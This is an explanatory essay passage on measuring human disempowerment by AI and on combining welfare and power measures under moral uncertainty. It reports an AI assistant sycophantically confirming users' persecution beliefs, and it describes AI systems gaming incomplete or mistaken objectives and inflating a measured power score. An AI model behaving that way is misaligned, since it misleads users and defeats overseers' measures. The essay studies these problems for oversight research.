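Counting the decisions people make is hard because a person can approve an AI system's recommendation without checking it. A bank manager might receive 200 loan recommendations a day from an AI system and sign all of them, and the bank's records would show that a person made every decision. The bank could count how often the manager overrules the system, but a low number might mean either that the system is very good or that the manager has stopped checking. To find out which, the bank could add some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and see how many the manager rejects.

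Economists already use labour's share, but it can mislead in both directions. If it fell from 60% to 40% while national income doubled, workers would earn a third more in total, though a strike might do less damage to the economy than before. A stable share would also be weak reassurance, because the share could stay high until quite late. If AI did nine tenths of a job, employers might pay well for people who could do the remaining tenth, until AI could do that too.

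Testing what AI systems can do could give an earlier warning, because a system could do well on a test of persuasion before anyone had used it to change votes. Kulveit and colleagues want more tests of how well these systems can write persuasive prose, influence people emotionally and create new ideologies, since most existing tests concern science and mathematics. Such tests would show only that a system could influence people, so Kulveit and colleagues also propose closer monitoring of the systems people already use.

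### Loss of agency in conversations with Claude

The analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is an example of such monitoring. They looked for harms to a person's beliefs, value judgments and actions, and call these three harms "situational disempowerment". In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince the person that the forest is just scrubland, pressure them into judging the development as if they cared less about nature than they do, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

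The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a more capable model rated each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A separate step grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so researchers could look for patterns without reading private messages.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In the most common pattern, the assistant agreed too readily with what the user believed. For example, it repeatedly confirmed some users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

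Moderate or severe potential for at least one harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

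The ratings are reasonably good but not precise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The first model also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Because Claude models did the rating, they may have missed problems in Claude's answers that another company's model would have flagged.

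With so many conversations, however, even a small change in a rare problem would show within weeks. In conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic released two new models around that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether they caused the rise. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

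A change in what people talk about could produce a similar trend. Suppose the rate of harm is 0.5% for software and 4% for everything else. If software's share of conversations fell from 40% to 20%, the overall rate would rise from 2.6% to 3.3%, even though neither kind of conversation had become more harmful. Companies that publish such figures should therefore break them down by subject.

The definition also leaves out much of what people usually mean by power. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values. The three people with no options in Concentrated might be equally clear-headed. So a low rate would be good news about chatbots, but it would not show that people had any influence over how society was run.

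Separate transcripts also can't show whether the effects last. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated episodes could build up, so that life comes to suit a person less and less as they keep acting on false beliefs or values that aren't their own. To measure this, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who used AI less.

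### Could people take control back?

These indicators describe only the present. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, and evidence about that must come from other sources.

One way to get some of this data would be to practise taking control back from AI. A hospital that uses AI to schedule staff and order supplies could switch the system off for one day each year and record what happened. If the shutdown caused only a two-hour delay in the first year but forced staff to cancel half of all operations in the fifth, the hospital would know that it was becoming dependent on the system, even if patient care had improved. The same test would work for a tax office or an electricity grid, although engineers would want to simulate the grid first.

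Lost skills would matter a great deal in such a test. Sharma and colleagues don't count a loss of skill as disempowering in itself. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go wherever they want. That is reasonable while the satellites work, but the sailor would need the old skill if the satellites failed or whoever controlled them refused access. An indicator of whether people could recover their influence should therefore count some losses that do no harm today.

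A successful drill would show that the hospital could manage without AI for a day, but not that a whole country could. Companies that gave up AI might lose customers to competitors that kept it, and a government that depended on AI for its security might forbid anyone to switch it off. A failed drill wouldn't prove that the hospital's dependence on AI was permanent, since it could retrain its staff. Organisations would probably learn most by running the drill before they hand a task over to AI completely, while the people who used to do it still work there.

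## How can measures that disagree be combined?

Even with perfect data, welfare and power would rank futures differently. The table gives two scores for each invented future. W is average welfare. P, calculated with ξ set to 1, is Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, which gives extra weight to people with few options.

| Future | W | P |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 9 | −1 |
| Open | 6 | 2 |
| Concentrated | 6.25 | −1.58 |
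| Hazardous | 3 | 3 |

Guarded is better than Concentrated on both W and P, so anyone who cares only about those two scores should prefer it, whatever weight they give to each. Economists say that Guarded dominates Concentrated. Dominance doesn't rank any other pair. For example, Open has far more power than Concentrated but slightly less welfare.

Even this result depends on which scores are included. If total power were a third score, Concentrated would have 24 bits and Guarded 4, so neither would dominate the other.

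*Accounting for Context* (2026) applies the same idea to moral theories. Under its "weak Pareto principle", if every theory ranks one action above another, any method of combining the theories must do so too. Some methods break it because they let the context decide how much each theory counts for each action. For example, someone who judged Concentrated by its welfare (6.25) and Guarded by its power (−1) would put Concentrated first. People make this mistake when they let each future's supporters choose the measure that makes it look good.

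### Setting a price on power

The simplest way to rank the other pairs is a weighted sum:

Score = W + λP

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points of average welfare that one bit of P is worth. Guarded ranks first if λ is below 1, Open if it is between 1 and 3, and Hazardous if it is above 3. Because λ determines which future ranks first, people who disagreed about the futures will now disagree about λ.

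The right weight also depends on how the scores are defined. If ξ were 2 instead of 1, P would be 0 in Guarded, 6 in Open and 8 in Hazardous. Someone who kept λ at 2 would then switch from Open to Hazardous, even though ξ is supposed to express aversion to inequality and everyone within each of these two futures has equal power.

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise. If welfare in Open were 4 instead of 6, no value of λ would rank Open first, because λ would have to be above 1.67 for Open to beat Guarded and below 1 for it to beat Hazardous. Someone who wanted a tolerable amount of both welfare and power might still choose Open.

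### Thresholds and strict priority

Instead of deciding how much of one score is worth a given amount of the other, people can set a minimum for one score and then maximise the other. Open has the most welfare among futures with a P of at least 0, and the most power among futures with a W of at least 5.

Both minimums need justification, because small changes to them can change the result. If the minimum for W were 6.1, only Guarded and Concentrated would pass, and Guarded would win. A fixed minimum for P also becomes stricter as the population grows. Four people reach a P of 0 if each can attain four goals, but eight people need eight goals each.

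A threshold is easiest to defend where crossing it makes a difference in kind. Going from one achievable goal to two gives a person a choice for the first time, and zero welfare is the point below which a life is not worth living. Both thresholds apply to individuals. A minimum for average welfare does not protect every individual, because the average can stay above it while some people are miserable.

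Strict priority goes further and uses the second score only to break ties in the first. Guarded ranks first if welfare has priority, and Hazardous ranks first if power does. Exact ties are rare when scores can take any value, so the second score would rarely matter. If welfare has priority, a gain of 0.001 in average welfare would justify taking away almost all of everyone's options. Maxipok gives this kind of priority to avoiding existential catastrophe, so its followers would form the authoritarian world government in the example from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

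*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning method that can give some moral theories strict priority over others. In its example, a utilitarian theory favors stealing insulin, while a theory that absolutely forbids stealing favors waiting. If the people affected rank one theory higher, the planner follows that theory. If they rank the theories equally, the planner needs another method.

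Treating small differences as ties, a plausible repair, can make the ranking circular. Suppose power has priority, differences of 1 bit or less count as ties, and Guarded has a P of 1 instead of −1. Guarded then beats Open on welfare, and Open beats Hazardous on welfare, but Hazardous beats Guarded because it has 2 bits more power.

### Leaving some futures unranked

People who can't agree on a value for λ may still agree on a range. Suppose everyone accepts that λ is between 0.5 and 2. Open ranks above both Hazardous and Concentrated throughout that range, so only Guarded and Open can be best. Guarded is better than Open when λ is below 1 and worse when it is above 1, so these two stay unranked.

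Being unranked is different from being equally good. If Guarded and Open were equally good, raising welfare in Guarded from 9 to 9.1 would make Guarded better than Open. But the two would still be unranked on this partial ranking, because Open would rank higher whenever λ was above about 1.03.

A partial ranking avoids false precision, but it can leave two futures unranked when decision-makers still have to choose between them. Those who find both futures acceptable have a reason to prefer the one that would be easier to change later.

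### Not knowing which measure is right

The methods so far assume that welfare and power both matter. Someone who thinks that only one of them matters, but isn't sure which, faces moral uncertainty instead.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several methods using the example of Kira, who must choose between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, so the only right choice is the pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a view that forbids pork. If she follows the view she finds most likely, she eats the pie, though she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being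 permissible. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. By choosing the curry, she would give up a little pleasure if only humans matter, but avoid a serious wrong if animals matter too.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a method that does consider the stakes. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option, and recommend the option with the highest expected value:

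Expected choiceworthiness = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness under that theory)

Suppose someone has 60% credence that W is the right measure and 40% that P is. If one bit is worth as much as one point of welfare, Guarded scores 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5 and Open scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If one bit is worth two points, Guarded falls to 4.6 and Open rises to 5.2. This is still a weighted sum, with weights that depend on both credence and the exchange rate between the two measures.

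The exchange rate is hard to find even for closely related theories. Suppose Annie is about to die, and a drug would give her nine more years. A utilitarian counts this as a gain of 9, while a prioritarian might compare the square roots of her total years of life with and without the drug. If Annie is 16, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit seems to be worth nine utilitarian units. If she is 64, the gain is about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit seems to be worth about 17.

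The same problem affects total and average welfare. If the two theories are scaled to give equal importance to a person's welfare in a world of one person, total welfare will determine nearly every choice about population in a world of billions. If they are scaled to match in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average welfare will determine nearly every choice. MacAskill and colleagues think many theories can be compared, but some probably can't.

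### Putting theories on the same scale

When theories can't be compared, one solution is to rescale them so that each has equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options under each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. For the four futures, this sets the highest W and the highest P to 1 and the lowest of each to 0.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that put almost every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in a theory on which all lies are equally forbidden. A lie would count as much under the second theory as 10 billion lives of agony under the first. It would be wrong for her to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory were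 0.000001%.

They instead equalise the variance, which measures how far a theory's scores typically lie from their average. A theory that puts most options at the extremes has a high variance, so they shrink its scores more. The table applies both methods to the four futures, with 50% credence in each measure.

| Future | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Open | 0.64 | 0.35 |
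| Concentrated | 0.27 | −0.52 |
| Hazardous | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Open wins narrowly under both methods. Guarded would win if credence in W were above 57% when the ranges are equalized, or above 52% when the variances are equalized.

The result also depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose we add a fifth future in which everyone has a welfare of 6 and no power, so P is −2. Nobody would choose it over Open, which has the same welfare and more power. But adding it increases the spread of the power scores, so the variance method shrinks them more, and Guarded now ranks above Open. We could avoid this by rescaling over all possible futures, but then we would have to decide what counts as one future, which is as hard as deciding what counts as one option.

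### A parliament of theories

In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), Bostrom pointed out that many moral theories reject maximising expected value, so using it to combine theories favours those that accept it. He suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes wins. This false belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain.

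Suppose 60 delegates want the highest W and 40 want the highest P. Without a deal, the 60 would vote for Guarded and the 40 for Hazardous, and the lottery would give an average W of 6.6 and an average P of 0.6. If the 40 agree to vote for Open and 20 of the 60 join them, the average W rises to 7.2 and the average P to 0.8, so both sides gain. Open wins by 60 votes to 40. With the same credences, both methods of rescaling would choose Guarded.

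However, the majority made this deal because it expected a 40% chance of Guarded, and it gets Open for certain. That gives it a W of 6, less than the 6.6 it expected without a deal. The compromise therefore depends on misleading the delegates.

Newberry and Ord also suggest that a parliament could choose compromises that a weighted sum would never select, such as Open with a welfare of 4. Delegates would have to dislike risk to agree to this, because some lottery between Guarded and Hazardous is better on average for both sides.

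A parliament limits fanaticism, which is when a theory with tiny credence dominates a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Under expected choiceworthiness, someone with a small credence that killing any insect is as bad as killing a person might have to arrange much of their life around not killing insects. In a parliament, that view would have only a few delegates.

But a parliament's choices can go in a circle. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A parliament that makes many separate decisions can also end up with a combination that every theory ranks below another available combination. Settling everything in a single vote would avoid this second problem, but nobody could work out the result.

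When measures disagree, people don't always need to choose one. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses dividing donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way. Separate communities could divide territory similarly, but a single world government can't be 60% Guarded and 40% Open.

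### When these methods favour waiting

Option value also applies to the choice between measures. Suppose W and P are equally likely to be the right measure, and one bit is worth one point. Guarded and Open both have an expected choiceworthiness of 4. If people first learned which measure was right, they could choose Guarded or Hazardous accordingly and average 6. So they should be willing to give up as much as 2 points to learn this, provided they start in a future they can leave.

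MacAskill and colleagues calculate what such knowledge would be worth to a foundation with $10 million to spend. Spending it on bed nets against malaria would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life. Spending it on a campaign for cage-free eggs would do as much good as 3.8 million such years if hens' living conditions matter, but the foundation's leader thinks there is a 1% chance that they do. Finding out for certain whether they matter would be worth up to $3.7 million. Reading philosophy that was right 90% of the time would be worth about $2.3 million. If it were right only 70% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the leader would buy the nets either way.

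A parliament might favour waiting more strongly, because delegates who believe in their own theory should expect further reflection to support it. Someone who follows only their favourite theory has much less reason to wait, because they ignore the chance that it is wrong.

### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose people agree on a combined score, such as W + 2P, and build an AI system to maximise it. The score still leaves out things they care about, such as knowledge or the natural world. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a robot's objective includes only some of the things that matter to people.

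Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of these four scores, and because attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers ask the system to raise only the first two. The total can rise to 20, when every score is 5. But the system keeps going until the first two are about 7.1 and the others are 0, which leaves a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total eventually fell below its starting point whichever two scores they had the system raise.

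They prove that continued optimisation of an incomplete objective makes people worse off than they were at the start, however good the optimisation method is, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each further gain is worth less and takes more resources. Second, at least one thing missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. If nothing important can fall very far, an incomplete objective may do little harm.

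One remedy is to require the robot to leave everything outside its objective unchanged, but this is hard when nobody has a full list of what to protect. Another is to let people keep revising the objective so that it always includes whatever they would currently gain most from improving. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. The robot must also preserve people's ability to revise the objective, so at least one human option has to stay open whatever the objective includes.

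Later work suggests the problem is harder for very capable systems. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have found it, but can't list every possible failure in advance. In their example, a humanoid robot that acts at random falls over, but a superintelligent one that pursues a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

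*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a useful intermediate state or go on to its real goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and can do so once every 1,000 steps, it averages 0.1 points per step. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state 5 points per step, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. An AI system that earned points for people's unused options might likewise discourage people from using them.

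### Constraint, warning sign or objective

The harm a flawed measure does depends on how people use it. If P is the objective, an AI system chooses Hazardous and keeps looking for ways to raise P. Heitzig and Potham propose maximising P only softly, which reduces this pressure.

If P is a constraint, the system maximises something else, such as welfare, as long as P stays above a minimum. With a minimum of 0, it chooses Open. It has no reason to raise P above the minimum, so it has less reason to exploit flaws in the measure. But if actually meeting the minimum would lower welfare, the system still gains by inflating the measured value of P, for example by counting trivial variants of a goal as new options. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term power never fall, or never fall below its starting level, but warn that this may be impossible. After an earthquake, for instance, every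 available action might leave people with less power than before.

As a warning sign, P would alert people to a problem without controlling the system. If it fell from 2 to −1, people would investigate, and they might decide that nothing was wrong. This is the safest use of a crude measure, because people can consider what it leaves out, but it only helps if they notice the warning in time and can still act on it. P would also become an objective again if anyone were rewarded for keeping it high. For example, if a government paid AI companies to do so, they would aim at P.
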